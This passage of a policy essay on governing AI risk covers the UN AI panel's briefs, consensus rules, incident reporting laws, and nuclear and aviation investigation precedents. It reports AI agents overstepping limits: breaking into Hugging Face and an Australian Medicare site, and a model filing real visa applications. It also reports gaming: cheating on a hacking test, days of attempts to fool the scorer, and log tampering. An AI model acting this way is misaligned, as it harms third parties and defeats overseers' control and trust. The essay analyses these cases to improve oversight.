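On the day of the launch, 21 September, some of the same members criticised alarming language. A reporter had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who said AI developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joëlle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, complained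 that people treated AI risk either as the end of the world or as unimportant. Bengio, the other co-chair, wanted to separate what scientists know from plausible extrapolations, on which experts disagree.

Barral's employer would benefit from calmer public debate. Bengio has no such interest and worries a great deal about extinction, but he drew much the same distinction. The members disagreed less about the evidence than about how to talk about it. Even so, a government could choose whichever of that day's quotations suited it, one about collapsing safeguards or one about exaggerated fears. The members could reduce this problem by agreeing on the wording of the press release as carefully as they do for the brief.

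Others objected that the panel had focused on the AI agents' behavior when it should have examined the company's. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving its agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing its rules weakly. They also criticize language that suggests human motives, such as a statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to help other agents. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the July report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, and argued that this attempt at neutrality was itself political.

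The critics are right that wording affects who gets the blame, and that a model's written reasoning is not a confession. But a company can be careless with a model that also has dangerous aims. The panel acknowledged the carelessness, writing that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked. Tucker and colleagues want to rely on legal liability, which would avoid the disputed claims about catastrophe. Liability would give companies a reason to take care, but no company could compensate for a true catastrophe, and the panel noted that some losses would be too large for one firm to cover.

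### Why the reports give no probability

Engineers can estimate the chance of a serious nuclear accident even though such accidents are rare. A 1975 American study of reactor safety broke a disaster into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a broken pump, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method works badly for frontier AI. It needs a fairly complete list of the ways a system can fail, and a general-purpose model working in the open world can fail in ways nobody has listed. Most research on AI catastrophes therefore describes scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

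Even when the failures are listed, they may not be independent. In the press release for the brief, Bengio gave three conditions for losing control: the AI has the wrong goal, it is able to act on that goal, and nothing around it stops it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each condition has a 10% chance of arising in a given system. If the conditions are independent, all three occur in one system in a thousand. If they always occur together, all three occur in one in ten. A more capable model may also be better at hiding its goals and finding gaps in its environment, so the estimate that assumes independence could be far too low.

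Opinion surveys do not settle the matter either. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Depending on the wording of the question, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The survey is useful evidence that researchers disagree, but people who are skilled at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

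A panel could still rate its confidence in each step of the argument separately. It might have very high confidence that agents can get around some network limits, because they have done so in real systems. It might have medium confidence that such behaviour would become harder to detect in more capable agents, and low confidence in any claim about when, or whether, people would permanently lose control. This would show governments which step is weak and what research would strengthen it.

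### Evidence that comes too late

The UN Scientific Panel calls its central difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait for it, they may decide too late. Climate change was gradual, so governments could at least begin to act in the three decades between the first report and the one that used the word "unequivocal".

Assessors of AI have much less time. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every seven months, it will double about 10 times in a six-year assessment cycle, or 18 times if it doubles every four months. At those rates, it will double about two to three times in a single year.

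Suppose AI can do a task that takes a person one working day when work on a report begins. After a year, it can do tasks that take three to eight days. After six years, it can do tasks that take about five years at the slower rate of growth, or about a thousand years at the faster one. The last figure is not a forecast, since the trend may well change before then. But a report that took six years would describe AI that had long been obsolete, so AI assessments have to be quicker than the climate panel's.

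Writing an assessment faster leaves less time to check it. The two main review periods for the climate panel's 2021 report lasted a total of about five months, partly because of the pandemic. The UN Scientific Panel had less time than that to write its entire report.

Some signs of haste in that report are small, such as the members affirming their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous". Others change the meaning. The executive summary states that automated chemistry laboratories have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold, but in the body of the report the increase is in the amount of data they process, which may not speed up discovery to the same degree. The summary also states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body, the figure is roughly 60%, applies only to the United States, and is based on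 a comparison with 1940.

None of these slips affects the findings on loss of control, and a longer process can still let worse errors through. In 2007 the climate panel wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim got through every round of review, and the panel admitted the mistake only in 2010. But governments that dislike a report will look for slips in it, and they will find them more easily if outsiders had little chance to check it.

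Thematic briefs are a reasonable compromise between speed and thoroughness. A brief covers one subject, so a few specialists can check it in weeks, and the annual report can be more thorough. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The panel's next annual report will inform the Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, so without the brief, governments would have waited most of a year. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates, keeping earlier versions listed so that readers can see what changed. The International AI Safety Report also published two short updates between its 2025 and 2026 editions.

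Briefs have their own bias toward dramatic incidents, which attract more attention than slow trends. Tucker and colleagues asked why the panel had chosen this case over all the others. The panel could answer such questions in advance by listing the kinds of event that would lead to a brief. It could also state which new observations would raise or lower its confidence in each main finding. Governments would then know how the panel would interpret those observations before anyone had a particular company or country to defend.

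Writing reports faster does not give a panel access to evidence that companies have not published. OpenAI's agents were already misbehaving in May and June 2026, while the panel was finishing a report that relied largely on laboratory experiments. The best real-world evidence on the panel's subject was then available only inside the company.

### One sentence under three rules

Suppose a panel's scientists have drafted this sentence: "Current safeguards cannot reliably keep highly capable AI agents under human control (high confidence)." What happens to the sentence depends on who has final approval of the text. The versions below are invented.

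| Rule | Sentence that might result |
|---|---|
| Governments approve each line | "Some AI agents may pose challenges for human oversight, and further research would be valuable." |
| Experts have full discretion | "Current safeguards cannot reliably keep highly capable AI agents under human control, although most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests and a few incidents." |
| Experts must record dissent | "Thirty-four members have high confidence that current safeguards cannot reliably keep highly capable AI agents under human control. Six think the evidence mainly shows poor security at a few companies." |

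Under **government approval**, the delegate of a country with frontier laboratories objects to the word "cannot". A delegate who wants access to AI fears that the sentence will justify export restrictions. The easiest way to satisfy both is to weaken the claim and drop the confidence level. The climate panel did something similar in Brussels in 2007. Its scientists had written with very high confidence that climate change was affecting many natural systems. After China and Saudi Arabia objected, the final sentence made the claim without a confidence level.

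Government approval has advantages even when it weakens a sentence. Delegates often ask useful questions, such as what "reliably" means. And if the US and Chinese governments both publicly accepted even a modest sentence, each would have some evidence that the other saw a danger, which a stronger sentence from experts cannot provide.

With **expert discretion**, the scientists keep their meaning and can finish quickly, but the government with frontier laboratories can say that it never agreed to the text. Readers also cannot tell whether all the writers believed the sentence or some had given up arguing.

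A **rule that dissent must be recorded** lets readers see how many members disagree and why, which helps a minister who has heard from one confident expert on each side. It also stops a determined minority from weakening the main finding, because the minority can state its view in a separate sentence. Lobbyists may quote the dissenters and ignore the majority. Requiring dissenters to sign their names, give reasons and cite evidence would limit this, and readers could then check whether any of them worked for a company that the finding could hurt.

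Expert discretion with signed dissents seems the best choice for AI at present. The evidence changes too quickly for governments to approve a report line by line, and if they did, those with the most to lose would have the most influence over the text. Governments could still negotiate a short statement in response to each finished report, perhaps at the Global Dialogue. This would give them something to accept in public without letting them change the scientists' text.

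### A conference as the judge of consensus

Bommasani, then at Stanford University, proposed in 2025 that AI researchers find their own consensus through NeurIPS, the field's largest annual conference. In Bommasani's view, researchers produce evidence and reports such as the International AI Safety Report bring it together, but somebody also has to establish what the field as a whole agrees on, and nobody was doing that for AI policy.

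NeurIPS has several strengths for the job. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers the following year. It already runs an online system for reviewing papers, which could also collect comments on a draft statement. Politicians do not control it, whereas the subject of the AI summits changed with each host and each American election.

But many of the people at NeurIPS work for AI companies or receive money from them, and these companies also help fund the conference. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks that conflict-of-interest rules, like those for reviewing papers, could manage it. Such rules may work for a statement about how well a test performs, but it would be harder to manage conflicts over a statement on whether companies should slow down, which could affect the salaries of much of the audience. AI researchers also have no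 special knowledge of virology, power grids or international law, all of which matter to an assessment of catastrophe. Governments would have no role, so they would have little reason to feel bound by the result.

Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN created its Scientific Panel, and warned that several parallel attempts at consensus could fragment that consensus. Now that the panel exists, the warning is a reason against a separate NeurIPS report. The conference could instead help the panel by organising open review of its drafts, or by asking thousands of researchers whether they agree with particular sentences. Either would provide some of the outside checking that the preliminary report lacked.

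### Whether consensus understates the danger

People who worry most about AI often argue that a consensus report is bound to be too mild. Suppose five experts put the chance of a serious loss of control within ten years at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. If they can publish only a minimum that all five accept, they will write "at least 1%", although their median estimate is 10% and their average is about 17%. A government planning for a catastrophe would want to know the higher estimates, even if it did not fully believe them.

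This happened in 2007, when the climate panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The figures left out faster movement of the ice sheets, because scientists did not understand it well enough to agree on a number. The next report, in 2013, included some of this effect and gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres for about the same period. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that year that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because they fear accusations of alarmism.

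Consensus does not always understate the danger. The error about Himalayan glaciers exaggerated it, and in the example of the five experts, a rule that they agree on a maximum would produce "at most 50%". The effect of consensus also depends on who the members are. Some critics think the UN Scientific Panel already gives catastrophic risk too much attention, and if they are right, watering down its text might offset that bias. A milder report that governments accept may also do more good than an alarming one they reject.

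It is better not to force every risk into a single agreed estimate. By 2021 the climate panel had managed this for sea level. Alongside its main range, it warned that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. It gave this warning low confidence and explained that the uncertainty came from the ice sheets. Governments approved the warning in their line-by-line review.

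An AI panel could treat loss of control in the same way, with a main finding on what AI agents have already done and a separate one on the worst outcome that members cannot rule out. Almost nothing about future AI can be ruled out completely, so the second finding would need a stricter test. The climate panel's warning was credible because it described a physical process that scientists had partly observed. An AI panel would have to set out the steps from today's agents to a catastrophe and show which of those steps researchers have already seen.

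## Obtaining evidence and investigating incidents

The best evidence on several of those steps is in companies' own records. During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computers during tests. Outsiders usually learned of it from a victim, a journalist or a late company statement. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google did not tell the public its Gemini model had hacked three companies until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, nearly two months after the hacks.

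Outsiders who want this evidence have to see the models before release or get the records after a failure.

### What outsiders found at OpenAI

Hugging Face discovered and contained the July attack by itself. Fortune reported that it had already gone to law enforcement when OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing days later. Early accounts attributed the attack to one or two agents, but at the end of August the evaluator METR put the number at about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 500 more had used the same unsanctioned message board, where the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

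*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, found when they worked together to investigate agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and some of them tried to tamper with the logs. An investigator who had only the final scores would have missed nearly all of this.

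The inquiry was still small, and OpenAI set its terms. Three investigators worked at the company's offices over a total of six days, and OpenAI decided which week of July counted as the incident. If all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file, so they can hardly have read everything. OpenAI could also redact the report, so the investigators sensibly stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it (METR's text on beSpacific, 2026). OpenAI published its own account the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the company had still not disclosed everything.

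Others wanted an inquiry with more authority. In late July ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, published a letter urging the Trump administration to investigate with the help of independent auditors. The signatories praised OpenAI for reporting the attack, but said the attack had shown how little insight the government had into frontier models.

Public databases are a poor substitute for investigation. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise press coverage of incidents. Its entry *OpenAI Bots Escape and Attempt Cyber Attack, Prompting Safety Warnings* (2026) describes an attempted attack, although the agents had broken in. Such a monitor is useful for counting news stories, but it cannot be more accurate than the stories.

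### Testing before release

Governments most regularly examine unreleased models through AI security institutes. A developer lets an institute use a model before launch, and the institute's testers try to make the model do dangerous things, such as plan a cyberattack. Britain's institute has worked this way with leading laboratories since 2023, but only because the laboratories agree to it.

Ten governments, counting the EU as one, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. They included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Members compare methods and run joint tests. In their first exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download, and learned that small differences in procedure could change a model's score. This work is valuable because two governments would struggle to agree that a model is dangerous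 if their tests gave different results. But the network has no right of access to anything. Each institute makes its own arrangements with developers and generally cannot give the others information it received in confidence.

In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. This too is voluntary. By September the White House was also using its position to control who else saw the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. An American official said that the government wanted to make sure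 US systems were secure first, and that the companies were American.

The security argument is reasonable for a short delay. If a new model can find holes in American networks, American officials will want to close them before more people can use the model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took as a softer stance on international safety work. The public episode lasted less than three weeks, but in that time a request from one office had cut the world's best-funded testing institute off from a leading model, even though Britain is a close American ally. A UN body with Chinese and Russian experts could expect much worse treatment.

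Testing before release also comes too late for some failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal, as was the one that broke into an Australian government website in June. A testing arrangement that begins when a company is ready to launch a product would have missed both incidents.

### The two Chernobyl reports

The 1986 Chernobyl accident showed nuclear experts the risk of an international body having to rely on the country it is investigating. Reactor 4 at the plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had set off radiation alarms that morning.

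In August a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented an account to experts in Vienna, many of whom found it surprisingly frank. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, wrote its first report from that account within weeks. The group had no independent inquiry to check the account against. It noted weaknesses in the reactor but mostly emphasized the actions of the operators, who had run a test at very low power with safety systems switched off.

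A commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator reopened the case and reported in 1991. The advisory group used its findings, along with other new Soviet work, to publish a revision in 1992 that gave two features of the design much more weight:

- In most reactors the reaction slows down when the cooling water boils. In this type, extra steam could speed it up.
- The control rods, which operators lower to stop the reaction, had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. When fully raised rods came down, the graphite pushed water out of the way and briefly raised the power at the bottom of the core. The emergency shutdown may therefore have helped to destroy the reactor.

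Soviet engineers had noticed the effect of the rods in 1983, during tests at a plant in Lithuania, but the designers had not fixed it. The group also withdrew some of its accusations. It had written in 1986 that regulations forbade running the reactor for long at such low power, but it now acknowledged that no such rule had existed. It still criticised the operators for departing from the test plan, but also blamed poor attitudes to safety throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

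The correction came too late to help the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer, whom a Soviet court had sentenced to ten years in a labour camp in July 1987.

The first report still had some use. Soviet officials had admitted the steam problem in Vienna and were already modifying their other reactors of the same type, so the report's wrong emphasis did more harm to justice than to safety. But anyone designing a body to investigate AI incidents should worry that the international experts learned the truth about the rods only when Soviet officials, in a more open political climate, were willing to tell them.

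An AI company would face a similar temptation to blame a junior engineer who set up a test badly, or a model's strange behaviour, and so draw attention away from managers who had been in a hurry.

### The convention on early notification

Governments reacted to the Soviet silence much faster than they corrected the account of the accident. Diplomats drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in under four weeks that summer, and it took effect in October 1986, six months after the explosion. If an accident at a reactor or another listed facility may send significant radiation across a border, the state involved must "forthwith" tell the countries it could affect, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then supply information that helps them protect people, such as weather data and measurements of the release.

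The convention's duty to report accidents has several gaps. The state where an accident happens decides for itself whether the radiation would matter to other states. It must report "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. Even an alarming near miss need not be reported if no radioactive material could have crossed a border. The convention gives nobody the right to investigate and sets no penalty for failing to report.

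In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied being the source, and no government has accepted responsibility. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had nothing to report.

The nuclear model would have to change to work for AI, for two reasons. First, it places the duty to report on governments, but a government may not know what has gone wrong inside a private laboratory, so the company would have to report as well. Second, AI incidents are harder to detect and trace. Fallout blows across borders and sets off alarms where it lands, and its chemistry reveals a good deal about its source. An AI agent that breaks into a poorly monitored computer may leave no trace that the owner notices, and nothing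 to connect it with a company on the other side of the world.

### Today's reporting rules for AI

Several governments require AI incident reports or soon will. Fischer and Presta compare the American state laws with the European one, and *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) describes the new federal instruction.

| Place | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
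|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | Both laws take effect at the start of 2027 |
| European Union | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| United States, federal | Immediately | An instruction from a White House task force, with no stated penalty |
| Australia | None yet | The government plans AI safety legislation in 2027 |

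The deadlines apply only if an event counts as an incident. Californian officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026. Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the American states' definition. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rule covered the attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) thinks the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the EU's definition arguably excluded it, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and no property was seriously harmed. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU anyway. The EU's AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

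*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the incident that preceded the federal instruction. An Anthropic model was supposed to practise filling in a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. Officials processed none of them. Anthropic told the department in October, and the next day the task force declared reporting a national security obligation.

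Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Officials leading the effort warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and they put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of building a reporting system. They did not discuss new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. For now, a company that doesn't report an incident risks angering the government but faces no specified penalty.

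One way round the problem of thresholds is to define incidents by the developer's own claims about its model. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers first give the government an argument, made up of specific claims, for why a model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens one of those claims is then an incident, which the developer must report within 24 hours. Suppose a company claims that its test agents cannot reach the internet. If one does, the company has to report it even if the agent only read a news site, because the claim was false. An event doesn't have to cause harm, such as a death or a power cut, to count as an incident. The weakness is that developers would write the claims themselves and could make them too vague to disprove easily, so officials would have to send back arguments that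 commit the developer to too little.

### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to deal with AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the body would write shared standards for containment, the methods that keep a model inside its test environment, and keep a registry of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. Developers would at first have to cut new models off from outside networks and accept independent oversight. The signatories wanted strict containment to begin without waiting for the new body.

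Accounts of the letter differ on how much companies would have to report. Reuters mentions "significant" incidents, while Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, writes that the signatories want companies to report every incident in which containment failed. The broader requirement would produce many more reports, most of them about minor incidents, but it would avoid the argument over thresholds that left the Hugging Face attack outside California's law.

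Three cases from 2026 suggest how a registry could reveal patterns across incidents. Anthropic's model could not load a practice form, so it used the real one. OpenAI's agents broke into a company to get the answers to a test. The agent in Australia failed to get data from one public body and went on to another. An engineer who saw only one of these cases might dismiss it as bad luck. Together, they suggest that current agents tend to look for a way around whatever blocks them, and that testers should check what an agent does when its task becomes impossible. Three cases that made the news are a small and biased sample, but a registry would show whether the pattern holds.

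Many useful agents need the internet, and developers cannot learn how they behave online by keeping them offline. The letter allows for this with the word "initially". A developer could begin with copies of websites and gradually open the real ones, although Anthropic's visa applications show that a copy provides little protection if the model can still reach the original.

Their fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. The evidence partly supports him, because OpenAI's agents escaped from environments with inadequate security, and proper sealing would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do.

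The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* interprets the same attack as a case of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its developers did not want. Better containment would have stopped the break-in, but it would not have removed the agents' tendency to cheat. METR also describes days of attempts to fool the scoring system, which are hard to attribute to a security flaw. The newsletter expects computer security to take years to catch up with AI.

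Investigators could test these readings against each other by putting the same model in a well-secured environment, giving it the same task and seeing whether it still looks for a way to cheat. If it seldom did, LeCun's explanation would be enough. If it kept trying, developers would be relying on security alone to stop it, and each more capable model would be harder to contain. Neither result would show that AI could cause human extinction. LeCun's view is in any case a weak argument against the letter, since the letter's first request is for better engineering and air-crash investigators spend most of their time on engineering failures.

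Another objection is that the new body would be unnecessary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. The Act does let the EU demand information, which no international body can do. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, is closer to the scientists' position and has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would cover testing and release as well as incident reports.

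### The Medicare breach, step by step

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It had tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved some non-public information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

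Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay day by day, using documents later tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. While officials were still passing the news up, the government was consulting on national standards that could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026).

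Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before its own investigation finished.

The total delay was 92 days. OpenAI took 54 to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and Australian officials took nine to tell their own leaders. A rule that gave OpenAI 24 hours from discovery would have saved about four weeks, which is worth having, but most of the delay came before the clock would have started. An international procedure would have to deal with all three periods. It might run like this:

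| Step | What happened in 2026 | Imagined procedure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach | By 12 August | 26 June, in a weekly check of every outside system its agents have reached |
| OpenAI notifies Australia | 10 September, by email to a public inbox | 27 June, by phone to a desk with staff on duty day and night |
| Senior officials know | 19 September | 27 June |
| The public gets a first account | Late September | By 27 July |

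OpenAI would call the Australian desk, which would alert Services Australia. OpenAI would also tell the US government and the international body within the same 24 hours. It should not have to go through the US government first, because that would add a step and the US government has reasons to hesitate. GovAI also wants better attribution, so that the owner of a computer can tell whose agent is attacking it. Services Australia could then have made the first call itself.

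Once the incident was discovered, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia would be allowed to delete relevant records. OpenAI would keep the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and actions, the exact version of the model and any alerts from its monitoring. Services Australia would keep its server logs, which organisations often overwrite after a few weeks or months. GovAI recommends that the rules specify which data developers must save. On the first day, OpenAI could give the international body a digital fingerprint of the files, which would show any later alteration without revealing their contents.

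Aviation has a good rule for deciding who leads an investigation. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built and operated it can send representatives. By the same rule, Australia would lead the inquiry into the Medicare break-in, with an American representative and specialists from the international body. They would ask why the agent lacked the usual safeguards, who had approved that, whether any monitor had noticed the break-in and what else the agent had reached. The last question was still open, as *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other Australian government systems may also have been affected.

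The investigators would publish a short factual account within 30 days, as air crash investigators do, and a full report within a year. They would hold back details of the weakness until Services Australia and anyone with similar software had fixed it. OpenAI could ask them to put trade secrets in a confidential annex but could not decide this itself.

After a plane crash, most of the wreckage is in the country that leads the inquiry. In this case the evidence was on OpenAI's computers, and Australian investigators had no power to collect it. The procedure would work only if OpenAI cooperated or American law required it to. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September would not have helped either, because Australia is not part of it. A treaty could solve this by requiring each member to make its own companies hand over records. Until there is one, a country's best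 way to get evidence is to use access to its market as an incentive, since a company that wants to sell to the Australian government has a reason to answer its questions.

### Learning, blame and secrecy

Under the aviation annex, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. People admit mistakes more readily when they will not lose their jobs or go to prison for it, and the Chernobyl trial shows how badly blame can be misplaced when the facts are incomplete. But a country will want someone held responsible when a foreign company's agents have broken into its computers. American law makes this difficult because the main hacking statute requires proof that someone intended the break-in, and the agents acted by themselves. The usual solution is to have one team look for causes, with its interviews kept out of court, while prosecutors or regulators collect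 their own evidence.

Compulsory and voluntary reporting suit different events. Companies should have to report serious break-ins, since those with the most to hide would otherwise stay silent. Compulsory reporting is harder to enforce for near misses, because only the people who were there know about them. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system to which American pilots report their own mistakes, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty. GovAI suggests trying a similar safe harbour for AI developers, but would also make reports of near misses compulsory, which could work where agents' activity is logged automatically. A safe harbour should cover the event but not the recklessness behind it, or companies could escape penalties for recklessness by reporting what happened.

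Keeping files confidential encourages candour and hides unpatched weaknesses from attackers. But it also lets the body and the companies grow comfortable with each other, while outsiders can't tell whether anything has improved. The scientists' letter proposes a sensible compromise in which reports go to the body at once and to the public later. Public release needs a set date, though, because without one companies can keep finding reasons to delay. Under the present arrangements, Anthropic's visa case and Google's hacks both went unreported for weeks or months.

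METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, including what "motives" drove the agents, The Decoder reported. This is a good use of scarce investigators, but it leaves open who decides which incidents are the worst, and a company should not be able to choose the ones that embarrass it least.

### Signs that an investigation is failing

Outsiders can often tell that an inquiry is in trouble before it reports:

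- The company under investigation decides which dates, models or documents are in scope, and the investigators cannot follow the evidence beyond them.
- Nobody ordered the company to keep its records, or the records turn out to have gaps around the most important hours.
- The investigators have a summary of the logs but not the logs themselves.
- The explanation stops at one careless employee or one odd model, and nobody asks why the other safeguards let the failure through. The first Chernobyl report had this fault.
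- Redactions have no stated reason, and the investigators do not say whether the missing parts affected their conclusions.
- The recommendations have no deadline, and nobody goes back to see whether the company carried them out.
- Another developer has the same accident a few months later because it never saw the findings.

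## Checking that states keep an agreement

An investigator starts from a known failure, but an inspector has to find a breach that a government may be hiding, or give other governments good reason to believe there isn't one. Nobody does this for AI yet, but the IAEA has inspected nuclear sites since 1962, and scientists have worked on detecting secret underground nuclear tests since the late 1950s.

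### The atomic agency's bargain

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect in July 1957. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) explains that the agency was to help states use atomic energy for peaceful purposes and to apply safeguards so that states did not put that help to military use. Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring the agency uses to check nuclear material.

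The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards at first covered only items supplied through the agency or volunteered by a state, so a government could accept inspectors at one reactor and keep them out of another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed much of that gap in 1970. States that join without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, and other members may not export such material to them without safeguards. A country that wants to buy reactor fuel therefore has a practical reason to let inspectors in.

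Much of the work is bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records everything that enters and leaves, and the state reports the figures to the agency. About once a year the operator takes stock, while inspectors weigh and sample a random selection of the containers. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything. The key figure is the "material unaccounted for":

(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

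If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg and then has 507 kg at the next count, 3 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, it may have been stolen, or the weighing may have been wrong.

The agency uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much material matters. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the definition as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, because a prepared state could turn it into a bomb in weeks.

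Accounting works less well as plants get bigger. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and their own presence on site.

If inspectors find a violation, the director general tells the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The board can demand that the state correct it, cut off the agency's help and report the state to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose binding penalties, and any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto them. In those five countries, the agency vouches only for material in "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

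### What Iraq and North Korea revealed

Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to open its whole nuclear programme, and inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha they had never entered. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash plan to make a bomb from its inspected reactor fuel before the agency could notice, but the war interrupted it. The inspectors had checked that Iraq's declarations were correct but had little means of checking that they were complete.

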